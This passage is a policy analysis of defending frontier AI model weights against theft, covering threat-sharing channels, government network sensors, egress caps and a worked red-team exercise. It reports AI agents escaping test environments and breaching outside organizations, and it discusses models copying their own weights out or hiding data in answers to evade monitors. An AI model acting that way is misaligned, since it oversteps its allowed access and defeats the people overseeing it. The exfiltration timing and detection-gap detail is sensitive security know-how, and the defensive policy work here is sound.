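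OpenAI had the best chance to stop the attack because it controlled the test. An alarm on connections leaving the test environment could have gone off before Hugging Face noticed anything. Threat sharing was a second line of defense in this case.

A channel might have helped more with the escapes that OpenAI and other developers disclosed afterwards, often weeks or months after they happened and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Anthropic, for example, disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three outside organizations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. If Anthropic knew about any of these breaches before July, rather than finding them all by looking back afterwards, a confidential warning could have prompted OpenAI to check its own test environments before the Hugging Face attack.

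Both companies had signed the Forum's agreement, which covered the subject because its category for dangerous abilities includes models that act autonomously. The rules therefore seem to be less of an obstacle than failing to notice an escape or being unwilling to admit it.

The breach is an imperfect test for weight theft, partly because the target was not a developer's store of secret weights. Investigators also got an answer within days because the attackers' owner looked for them and came forward. A foreign intelligence service would do neither, so victims would depend much more on comparing evidence with each other. Still, the case shows that a channel limited to six developers would leave out companies that an attack on the industry could easily involve.

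### Who should run it

| Host | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Its members already have a signed agreement and legal safeguards | It has few suppliers, and the companies it serves control it |
| The IT industry's sharing center, IT-ISAC | It already exists and handles ordinary cyber threats | Weight theft would be one subject among many |
| Homeland Security's proposed AI-ISAC | It could have closer access to government intelligence | It hasn't opened, and companies may doubt its legal protections |
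| CAISI | It already has voluntary contacts with many developers | It also reviews their models |

The organizations with a stake in the choice have fairly predictable views. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the centers that already exist. Meserole also opposes creating entirely new channels, arguing that building on trusted relationships is faster. He may well be right, since the Forum had a working agreement when the federal center existed only in a memo.

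A government host has intelligence about foreign spies that an industry group can't easily get. CRISP's possible early warning about Volt Typhoon came through that kind of government connection. According to Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, an August 2026 report called for the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency, which would give developers access to more federal services.

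Companies have reasons to hesitate, though. Homeland Security's new framework for private talks with industry, ANCHOR-CI, leaves out the liability protections that its predecessor gave participants, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that centralized federal sharing hasn't delivered what its supporters promised. Its main evidence is that Automated Indicator Sharing, a federal service, lost most of its participants between 2020 and 2024. That is good evidence against building another automated feed of addresses, but weaker evidence against a small group of analysts who know the companies they call.

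The host also has to keep reports away from regulators, as the E-ISAC does within NERC. This would be easy to arrange now, because AI developers have no equivalent of NERC yet, but it could get harder. The U.S. House's *Frontier Act* (2026), a July 2026 bill, includes unauthorized access and exfiltration (copying data out) in its definition of a "critical safety incident". The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in a voluntary exchange can trigger a duty to report.

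The grid keeps voluntary warnings separate from compulsory reports, and the same rule would work for AI. A developer could warn its rivals within hours and report to a regulator by the legal deadline. Under that rule, CAISI would be an awkward host for the center because it has agreements with some developers to review models before release. A company waiting for a review might not want to tell the same agency about a recent break-in.

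For now, the best option seems to be for industry to host the center, with a few government analysts as partners. Meserole asks for clear guidance on when the public could obtain information that a company has volunteered to an agency, and the partnership would need that guidance first.

### Why not just call each other?

Six companies have little need for a portal, a watch team and a budget to stay in touch. Their security chiefs can exchange phone numbers, and a call is faster than a report that passes through an analyst. Even the E-ISAC asks utilities to phone during an attack.

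Direct sharing works for an emergency between two companies that already trust each other, but it works less well as the group grows. Six companies form 15 pairs, and each pair may need its own confidentiality agreement. Adding 14 cloud companies, chip makers and platforms like Hugging Face makes 20 companies and 190 pairs. With a center, each company signs one agreement.

Companies that rely on phone calls also miss patterns. The link between the four engineers who heard from the same consultancy would emerge only if each engineer's security chief thought an odd email was worth a four-minute call to a rival, and most wouldn't. An analyst who receives minor reports from every company can compare them without asking anyone to decide in advance which ones matter.

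A company's lawyers may also forbid the call. With a signed agreement, an engineer knows at 3 a.m. what she can say and to whom, which matters more than the technology used to send the message. The Forum's members have already done that legal work, so the cheapest improvement would be to extend their agreement to the main cloud and chip companies and hire a few analysts to read the warnings that come in. The Forum could then publish each year how many warnings about attempted theft its members sent, and how many hours passed between the first company noticing an attempt and the others hearing of it.

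## Government-assisted monitoring of AI developers' networks

A threat-sharing center helps only after somebody at one of the companies has noticed something. CRISP requires less of its members because its sensors automatically send records to a government laboratory. A similar program for AI developers would have one advantage over CRISP, because stealing weights over a network requires moving a very large file, while a spy in a utility's network can stay inactive for years.

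### What the sensors would watch

CRISP's sensor sits at the border of a utility's office network. AI developers keep their model weights mostly in data centers, so a version of CRISP for them would need sensors on at least three kinds of connection.

| Connection | What the records would show | What might give a thief away |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing traffic from the servers that hold weights | How much data left, when, and for which address | A steady flow to an address that isn't a customer's |
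| Links between data centers and offices | How much data moved between the company's own sites | Hundreds of gigabytes heading for an office where nobody needs a full copy of the weights |
| Administrator access | Which address logged in, when, and for how long | A login from a router that foreign hackers control |

A developer can count the bytes on the first two connections without help. Government intelligence matters most for the third, because a company can't tell by itself which routers foreign hackers have hijacked.

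The links between sites matter because a thief might copy the weights from a well-guarded data center to a poorly guarded office machine, then send them out from there a month later.

### How long it takes to copy a model

The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A byte is eight bits, so a one-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second, copying it takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit (1 million bits) a second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

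| Outgoing speed | 1 terabyte | The same file, shrunk to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days |

CRISP's automatic alerts went out every five to 15 minutes, so at the highest speed the thief could finish before anybody opened one. Only equipment that cuts the connection automatically would be fast enough to stop the theft.

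At the lowest speed, an analyst has three months to detect the copying before it finishes. Mandiant found that espionage groups stayed hidden for a median of 122 days. An intruder who started copying on the first day and stayed hidden that long would finish about a month before being found.

This is the reason for capping outgoing data, which security specialists call egress limiting. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever method they used. A cap therefore works even against a group that no intelligence agency has heard of. Anthropic already uses one, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

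Setting the cap is harder. A thief can compress the weights first, a problem that *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines, so the developer has to plan for the smaller file in the right-hand column. The cap also has to leave room for customer traffic. A data center answering 100,000 people at once, at 200 characters a second each, would send 160 megabits a second, so a cap of 1 megabit a second would shut down the business. An intruder sending data out at 1 percent of that rate would have a one-terabyte file in 58 days. Customer traffic surely varies by more than 1 percent from one hour to the next, so a sensor at the company's outer edge that measured only volume would not detect the theft.

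There are two solutions, and a developer could use both. One is to shrink the legitimate traffic. Text compresses far better than weights, so a developer that compresses its answers can set a lower cap on outgoing traffic without cutting off customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests going further by having the most capable model answer only short questions from a weaker one, which then writes the full text for the customer.

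The other is to move the cap and the sensor inward, to the servers that hold the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), drafted for a non-profit task force, proposes rules for this. SL5, or Security Level 5, is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft confines the weights to "weight enclaves", isolated groups of servers that each occupy a single building, and uses hardware to limit how much data can leave. Staff would carry anything larger on encrypted drives. According to the draft, this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which is a serious drawback for companies that want to do so.

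Little traffic is expected at an enclave's boundary, so a sensor there has a much better chance of noticing something unusual. But a CRISP-style device doesn't fit this design easily, because the draft's network has no connections to the outside world and a sensor that sends records to a government laboratory would add one. Government monitoring therefore seems better suited to developers' present networks than to the isolated enclave that the task force hopes to make possible by 2028 or 2029.

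### What the government has offered

The RAND (2024) report that introduced the five security levels is the usual starting point for these discussions. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, six of them government specialists in information security. They identified 38 attack methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND argued that the large size of the weights makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. It also favored interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to copy the whole weights file.

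RAND addressed all of this advice to companies. It left government action outside the report's scope, though it said governments could do more to help.

The SL5 draft identifies several gaps that companies can't easily fill alone. For example, only the government and its contractors can get the strongest class of NSA-certified encryption equipment or use the government's program for trusted chip manufacturing. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough. They suggest that developers may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or a new law, but they don't propose a government sensor.

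President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security assigned a civilian body, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, to advise developers on security risks, according to R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump rescinded that memorandum on June 5, 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*.

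The new memorandum contains the closest thing to an official proposal for CRISP-like help. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include:

- sharing threat intelligence,
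- joint exercises in which red teams attack AI systems,
- help with vetting staff,
- joint research on security that companies couldn't do alone,
- better physical and cyber security for data centers, and
- technical support like that given to defense contractors.

The memorandum doesn't mention sensors on developers' networks, although the last two items could easily include them. The word "may" means an agency could satisfy the order with a few briefings.

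### What is in force in late 2026

The 120 days ended on October 3, and no agency seems to have announced a partnership under that paragraph. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the agencies would have good reasons not to announce one.

The memorandum assigns the NSA's part of the work to its AI Security Center. The agency now calls it the Super Intelligence Security Center, because in September Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page says the center's mission is to promote secure AI in the government's national security systems and among defense contractors. The center also promises "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry, but the page doesn't describe any service that a developer could sign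 up for.

The NSA is talking to developers, but largely about access to their models rather than monitoring their networks. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). An executive order of June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets developers volunteer unreleased models for up to 30 days of government access and has the NSA's director decide which models qualify. The tests under the order measure how well a model can hack, not how well its developer protects it. Kosiba's remarks didn't confirm that the program was fully running.

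The Commerce Department's center, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, has agreements with developers. NIST (2026), its parent agency, said in May that the newest ones support information-sharing and testing in classified settings, and that experts from across government may take part. The agreements at least show that developers will do classified work with officials. But they are mainly about what models can do, and NIST's announcement doesn't commit anyone to warn a developer about an intruder.

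The center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, not much more than the $8 million that CRISP alone cost in 2016.

The clearest example of threat sharing so far is a public advisory that the NSA, the FBI and CISA published on September 8 about Chinese companies that distill American models. Any developer can read it without a security clearance, but the accused companies can read it too. None of these published arrangements promises developers a regular supply of classified intelligence or puts a government sensor on their networks.

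### Whose data would pass the sensor

Most of the traffic at a utility's border comes from its own staff, whereas an AI developer's outgoing traffic consists largely of answers to users' questions, which may concern an illness, a divorce or a company's unreleased software. Even if the text were encrypted, the records would show which addresses used the service and when, and an intelligence agency could learn a good deal from that about, say, a newspaper or a foreign ministry.

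NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to respect privacy law when they use AI. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memo only "pays lip service" to such protections. EPIC is criticizing the government's own use of AI, not sensors, but a monitoring program would start with little trust from groups like this.

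Foreign customers have more reason to object, since American surveillance law protects them less. A developer could reassure them by leaving the sensors out of its European data centers, but if those data centers hold the same weights, a thief could steal them there without the sensors' monitoring.

Foreign staff raise a different problem, because the US government normally grants security clearances only to citizens and AI developers hire engineers from all over the world. The engineer who best understands a storage system may therefore not be allowed to hear why the government is worried about it. The program would need few clearances, though. Ten people at each of the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement would make 60, fewer than the 67 that the Department of Energy had active for its own threat sharing in 2022. The program could also send out only unclassified conclusions,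 as CRISP mostly has.

### Companies that distrust the state

Utilities that join CRISP aren't usually in a dispute with the Department of Energy, but Anthropic spent much of 2026 in one with the Pentagon, which the NSA belongs to. The company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

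The NSA still kept using Anthropic's model. A contract under negotiation would bar the model from processing Americans' data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. So the two sides can agree on written limits even while they are fighting in court. But limits on a product are easier to agree on than limits on a sensor, because a company can see what it is selling.

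NSPM-11 gives companies another reason for caution. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is that no supplier should be able to switch off an AI system the military depends on. A developer might reasonably worry that records from a security sensor would be used in a contract dispute. The memorandum allows waivers of up to a year at a time for threat intelligence sharing, so a company that had lost its contracts could still receive warnings.

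Companies may also fear that the NSA would use what it learned for hacking. An NSA official told The Washington Times (2024) that the agency's center for working with private companies plays no part in offensive operations. That may well be true, but outsiders can't verify it, and a later director could change the practice.

The Department of Energy could bring CRISP to utilities because it knows the industry, belongs to the intelligence community, has laboratories that can do the analysis, and doesn't audit utilities against the CIP standards. No agency has the same combination of strengths for AI. The NSA has the best intelligence, but it is also a spy agency and a customer of AI developers. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the June order gave the key decision about models to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body. CAISI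 knows the models, but it is small and its staff have recently begun reporting informally to the White House.

The Energy Department may be the best candidate to help monitor AI developers' networks. NSPM-11 already names the energy secretary among the officials who must form partnerships with AI companies, and the department's laboratories have analyzed CRISP data for years. Their analysts would have to learn how AI data centers work, but a hijacked router looks much the same whether it leads to a utility or to an AI company.

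### A version that companies might accept

A program that took these objections seriously would differ from CRISP in several ways:

1. **Placement.** Sensors go on administrator access, on links between sites and at the boundary of the servers that hold weights. They stay off the connections that carry customers' conversations.
2. **Matching on site.** The government puts its list of hostile addresses in a sealed device at the developer's data center, and the device reports only matches and daily totals. The laboratory never receives the full records.
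3. **An independent operator.** A national laboratory or a non-profit contractor runs the devices. Its contract with the developer forbids passing anything to regulators, to contract officials or to the NSA's collection staff.
4. **Automatic blocking.** The developer's own equipment cuts any connection that exceeds the cap, without waiting for the laboratory.

Matching on site has drawbacks. CRISP's analysts can search old records for a group that nobody had identified at the time, and compare data from several utilities. They couldn't do either with a device that reported only matches, unless each developer kept its own records for a year or more and agreed to search them on request. Keeping a secret list in a private building also risks exposing it, so agencies might offer only their less sensitive intelligence.

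Cost should be a much smaller obstacle for AI developers than it was for small utilities. CRISP cost several hundred thousand dollars to install in 2016, and any of the largest AI developers could afford a sensor that cost ten times as much.

### What a sensor could prove

CRISP gives outsiders no assurance, but an AI version could provide some if the operator published a few totals.

Suppose a developer says that it limits outgoing data from its weight servers to 1 megabit a second, which allows at most 10.8 gigabytes a day. A reviewer who reads the settings can confirm only that the limit was in force that day, on the equipment the developer chose to show. A sensor would record how much data left on every day of the year. If it recorded 400 gigabytes on one day, the claim was false. If every day stayed under 10.8 gigabytes, the sensor's operator could say so publicly without revealing anything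 about the model or its customers.

The totals would need some interpretation, because a year at the full limit is about 3.9 terabytes, enough for nearly four copies of a one-terabyte file. The operator would therefore also have to report how close the flow usually came to the limit and whether all of it went to expected destinations.

A sensor also provides no information about connections it isn't installed on. The operator would have to inspect the building for other routes out and repeat the inspection whenever the developer added equipment, which happens constantly in this industry. The operator could also try to send out a harmless file the size of a model to see whether the cap held. The government security catalog that the SL5 draft builds on already calls for such tests.

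Publishing totals makes joining riskier for a developer with weak security, so some companies might refuse. That might be acceptable, since customers and governments would also learn something from a refusal.

### What it would miss

Some attacks don't involve sending a large file. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that someone with ordinary customer access can extract approximate weights over time, or use a model's answers to train an imitation. Their traffic would look like a busy customer's. An intruder could also hide pieces of the weights inside normal-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking answers for this, and allowing a server to send a message only in reply to an incoming request. Both measures require access to the developer's systems, which a government sensor wouldn't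 have.

The ideas behind a model can leak through even smaller channels. A later RAND report on protecting these "algorithmic insights" notes that they can leak in conversations or when somebody sees a screen.

Insiders are the largest gap in network monitoring. An administrator who moves weights between data centers can copy them during an expected transfer. Network sensors also can't detect someone carrying out a one-terabyte memory card, which is about the size of a fingernail. Strict caps on network transfers could make this worse by pushing large legitimate transfers onto physical drives, so that the company depends on whoever carries them.

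The SL5 draft would control people directly. Only people with the highest of five levels of vetting could enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and even they would have to work in pairs. Wireless devices would have to stay outside. The draft also counts AI models as possible insiders, since a model might try to copy its own weights out. A cap at the boundary would work against that too, as long as the model couldn't change the settings or persuade an employee to carry the drive out.

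The NSPM-11 offer to help with vetting could do more than any sensor to protect a developer from human insiders. An intelligence agency may know that an applicant's former employer is a front for a foreign government, or that a recruiter who contacts engineers works for one. Help with vetting would also worry foreign staff more than other kinds of help, because a company that asks the government about its employees may get back an unexplained negative answer about someone who has done nothing wrong.

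## Exercises for the theft of model weights

The presidential memorandum that offers AI developers help with vetting their staff also offers them joint exercises, and GridEx is the obvious example to follow. GridEx players assume that the attackers have already succeeded, and they practice restoring power. A developer whose model weights have been stolen has nothing to restore, because its own copy still works, but the thief now has a working copy too.

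Developers can't count on keeping thieves out, either. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report, which concluded that neither AI labs nor existing data centers were secure enough to stop state hackers from stealing weights. *After Mythos*, from the policy institute IAPS, makes a similar judgment about most frontier companies. These are expert opinions, and developers may know more about their own security, but nobody has published a test that contradicts these opinions.

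An exercise for AI developers should therefore cover what still helps once an intruder is inside. Staff have to notice the copying while it is under way and stop it. Stopping it halfway helps a lot, because a model processes text through its layers in order, and a copy that lacks half the layers will probably produce nonsense. If the intruder gets the whole file, the company and the government have to decide what to do next, and here the GridEx aim of limiting damage does apply. For example, if the stolen model is good at finding flaws in software, software companies may have a few days to fix the worst flaws in their products before the thief has the model running.

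### The exercises on record

In June 2024 CISA ran the first federal tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts from companies and agencies spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia, working out how they would share information and cooperate. The companies included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and several security firms, according to Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024).

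CISA didn't disclose what the simulated incident was, as is usual for tabletop exercises, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA's definition of an AI incident covered threats to a system's confidentiality, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA, industry partners conduct artificial intelligence tabletop exercise to inform upcoming playbook* (2024), so weight theft would have qualified. But CISA described the scenario only as an incident "involving an AI-enabled system", which could equally describe an incident unrelated to weight theft, such as one involving a hospital's chatbot.

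A second exercise, described in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, added international participants and tested a draft of the agency's playbook on reporting AI incidents. The playbook seems to be the main public result of the two exercises.

More is known about three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026). RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members. In the opening turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-funded model, for large numbers of cyberattacks. Then a competitor publicly released the weights of an equally capable model with few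 safeguards.

The later part of this scenario resembles the aftermath of a theft, although nobody steals anything. Officials could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer while only FlowGPT was involved, but they had no company to pressure over the downloadable model. They also spent time debating whether they were in a crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. And they had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. After a real theft, officials would depend on the developer for even more information, including what had been stolen, and the developer would have a strong reason to reassure them.

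In *Red Kraken*, a wargame by the Washington think tank CSIS, an AI agent played China. The agent disrupted the contractors that move the US military's supplies, then attacked the AI software that plans shipments, including its training data and access keys. The agent aimed to corrupt the Americans' decisions, so the game offers little guidance on theft.

No developer seems to have published the results of an exercise in stealing its own weights, though some probably run them privately. The best public evidence on how quickly companies notice intruders of this kind comes from accidents. Ondrejka (2026) notes in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models broke into during tests hadn't noticed by themselves. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff turned to AI to reconstruct the attack. The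 commercial models they tried first refused to help, because their safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so the staff had to use a Chinese model. With it, they reconstructed the attack in a few hours from a log of more than 17,000 events. Ondrejka's company sells AI software to the military, and he wants defenders to have easier access to such tools. Even so, an exercise could help a company discover such refusals before a real attack.

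### How regulators have banks attacked

Bank regulators in the United Kingdom have run much more demanding tests since 2014. In their program, CBEST, hired hackers attack a bank's real systems while a regulator oversees the test. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* sets out each step.

The regulator writes to a bank to request a test. The bank forms a control group of a few senior people, the only staff allowed to know about it, and the group agrees with the regulator on which services to attack, such as payments. The security team is not told, so it responds as it would to a real attack.

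**The intelligence report** takes about ten weeks to prepare. An accredited company studies the bank as an attacker would, looking for exposed servers, leaked documents and employees who describe their work online. It identifies the groups most likely to attack the bank and writes scenarios based on real cases. It must consider a malicious insider and a compromised supplier.

**The attack** takes about 14 weeks. Accredited testers try to capture agreed targets, called flags, on live systems unless there are legal or ethical reasons not to. The control group can halt the attack at any time. Real attackers may have months to prepare, so if the testers get stuck, the group can give them help, such as a working login, which the testers must note in their report. Afterwards the testers interview the defenders, assess how well they detected and responded to the attack, and give an opinion on what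 the testers could have achieved with more time.

**The repair plan** comes last. The bank drafts it, and the regulator comments on it and then follows the repairs for six to 12 months or longer. Banks don't pass or fail the test. The test itself usually takes nine to 12 months.

The Bank of England expects some banks to be tempted to cheat. Testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that a bank has warned its defenders about the test, left out weak systems or pressed the testers for a favorable report.

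The European Union has a similar system, based on the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). Large banks must undergo such a test at least every three years, according to *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. The attack on live systems must last at least 12 weeks, and the testers and defenders then review it together, according to *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, an unofficial guide to the law.

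Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), the authority ends the process with an attestation, which helps supervisors in other countries recognize the test. The attestation lists the test's dates, the services attacked, the number of days the attack lasted, and whether the bank used its own employees as testers. A supervisor can learn from it that a serious test took place, but it contains no score and does not show whether the bank noticed the attack.

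The British regulators do publish combined findings. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which the testers succeeded with 469 tactics, about 36 per test. They found unpatched systems, passwords in spreadsheets and help desks that barely checked who was calling. Some firms were poor at detecting data leaving their networks, and some inspected traffic so weakly that testers could hide among legitimate connections. These last two weaknesses should most concern an AI developer trying to prevent the theft of model weights.

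These companies are heavily regulated, so the tests do seem to find problems that ordinary supervision misses, but it is less clear that the problems get fixed. According to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, the regulators said that their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defenses. Perhaps repairs don't last, or different firms make the same mistakes each year. The regulators could settle this by publishing how firms did on their second test compared with their first.

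### A worked exercise

The bank test needs few changes to suit an AI developer. An imaginary company, Larch, has a new, unreleased model whose weights fill one terabyte. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* treats the theft of unreleased models as the main risk to US interests.

Four people at Larch know about the exercise. An outside observer from a national laboratory chooses the date, times the exercise and receives copies of the security records. An intelligence company wrote the scenario, in which a foreign government has bribed a contractor who maintains Larch's storage. Larch puts a decoy, one terabyte of random numbers, on the same servers as the real weights and gives it a similar name. The red team may copy only the decoy, and only to a machine that the observer controls.

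The team starts with the contractor's login and copies the file at 50 megabits a second, or 22.5 gigabytes an hour. Copying all of it would take about 44 hours.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 a.m. | The red team logs in as the contractor and starts looking for the weights |
| Wednesday, 10:00 p.m. | It starts copying the decoy |
| Thursday, 7:30 a.m. | An alarm reports unusual traffic, and an analyst mistakes it for a backup and closes it |
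| Thursday, 11:00 a.m. | Another analyst connects the traffic with the contractor's login and declares an incident |
| Thursday, 2:00 p.m. | Staff disconnect the server and block the account |
| Thursday, 8:00 p.m. | Larch's security chief phones the government |
| Friday | Executives and officials meet to discuss what they would do if the whole file had gone |

The observer records four results:

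- **Time to detect:** 13 hours, from the start of the copying to the declared incident.
- **Time to isolate:** 3 hours, from the declared incident to the end of the copying.
- **Time to notify:** 9 hours, from the declared incident to the phone call.
- **Share copied:** 36 percent of the file, or 360 gigabytes.

The share copied follows from the other numbers:

*share copied* = *r* × (*d* + *i*) / *S*

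Here *r* is the copying speed, *d* the time to detect, *i* the time to isolate and *S* the file size. At Larch, *r*(*d* + *i*)/*S* = 22.5 × (13 + 3) / 1,000 = 0.36.

Under this formula, the result depends heavily on the thief's methods. If the red team had first shrunk the file to a tenth of its size, it would have finished copying it in about four and a half hours, before the first alarm. Larch could speed up its analysts, but capping outgoing traffic at 5 megabits a second would help more. With that cap and the same 16-hour response, the thief would get only about a third of even the shrunken file.

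The table also shows that the red team spent 61 hours in the network before it copied anything. An alarm on the contractor's odd behavior during that time could have been an easier way to prevent the theft.

The result of a single run may depend mostly on who was on shift that night. The red team should make several attempts, at different speeds and by different routes, over about three months, the usual length of the attack phase in a bank test. If the defenders miss an attempt completely, the observer should record a miss and leave it out of the average time. Larch's analysts should also use their usual AI tools on the records to find out whether the tools refuse.

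Friday's meeting is the part that resembles the GridEx tabletop. Its participants might have to decide:

- whether to warn other developers that day, and how much to tell them,
- who checks Larch's account of what the stolen model can do,
- whether to warn software companies publicly, which would also tell the thief that the Americans know, and
- how large a confirmed transfer would make the theft a national emergency.

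They should also decide in advance whether officials may ask Larch to leave an intruder connected so that the intruder can be watched. Federal officials did this for about a month at the utility in Littleton. Larch would have lost 22.5 gigabytes for every hour of watching.

### What the observer changes

Larch could run a similar exercise by itself, as utilities do in GridEx.

| | Larch plays alone | An outsider observes |
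|---|---|---|
| **How it begins** | A planner sends an analyst a message about a strange login | The red team logs in and tells nobody |
| **The first alarm** | It probably never comes up, because the analyst already knows that something is wrong | The records show that an analyst closed it |
| **Time to detect** | There is nothing to measure | 13 hours |
| **What outsiders learn** | That Larch took part | What the red team attacked, and four results |

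It is still worthwhile for Larch to run exercises alone, because they are cheaper, it can hold them every month, and staff will admit mistakes more freely when no outsider is taking notes. But an exercise that starts by telling people about the intruder can't test whether they would have found one. Liberty Eclipse partly shares this limitation, because its defenders know that somebody will attack.

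Companies also tend to rate themselves generously. In the 2025 bank tests, firms rated their own handling of threat intelligence above target in every area. The ratings could be fair, since handling threat intelligence is a different skill from catching an intruder, but a customer would be unwise to rely on them.

### Leaks, rehearsals and a shortage of judges

A report on how a red team reached Larch's weights would be very useful to a real thief. Banks deal with this by giving each test a code name, limiting who knows about it and removing names and technical details from the report before the regulator sees it. The regulators then combine the findings, so readers can't tell which bank had which weakness. Combining findings would protect AI developers much less, because there are so few of them.

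Even the four numbers could help an attacker. A thief who knows that Larch takes 16 hours to stop a copy would plan to finish in 15. The observer could instead wait until Larch has made its repairs, then publish only whether the red team got more than, say, 5 percent of the file. A thief would learn very little from this, and customers and governments would still have a result to rely on.

A company that knows a test is coming can also prepare for it and neglect everything else. The observer can reduce this by keeping the date secret and choosing the route. Some rehearsal is harmless, since a company that practices disconnecting servers quickly gets better at it. A harder problem is that Larch could improve its time to detect by making its alarms so sensitive that they go off all day, and its analysts would soon ignore them. The observer should therefore count false alarms as well.

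Another difficulty is that banks pay their own testers, as Larch would, and a testing firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to be gentle. British regulators now press banks to change testers between tests. If AI developers did the same, each new firm would add more outsiders who know how to reach the weights.

The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem. Companies that test banks' security must employ people who have passed special examinations, and few people outside the developers and cloud companies know how the servers that store model weights work. Many of those who do have worked for a developer or would like to.

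Most of the steps in stealing model weights, such as bribing contractors, using stolen logins and finding poorly watched storage, are familiar to anybody who tests banks' security. An experienced team would therefore need specialist help mainly for the last step. The observer needs even less expertise. Someone from a national laboratory doesn't have to understand how a model works to check when the copying started, when it stopped and how much of the decoy reached the other end.
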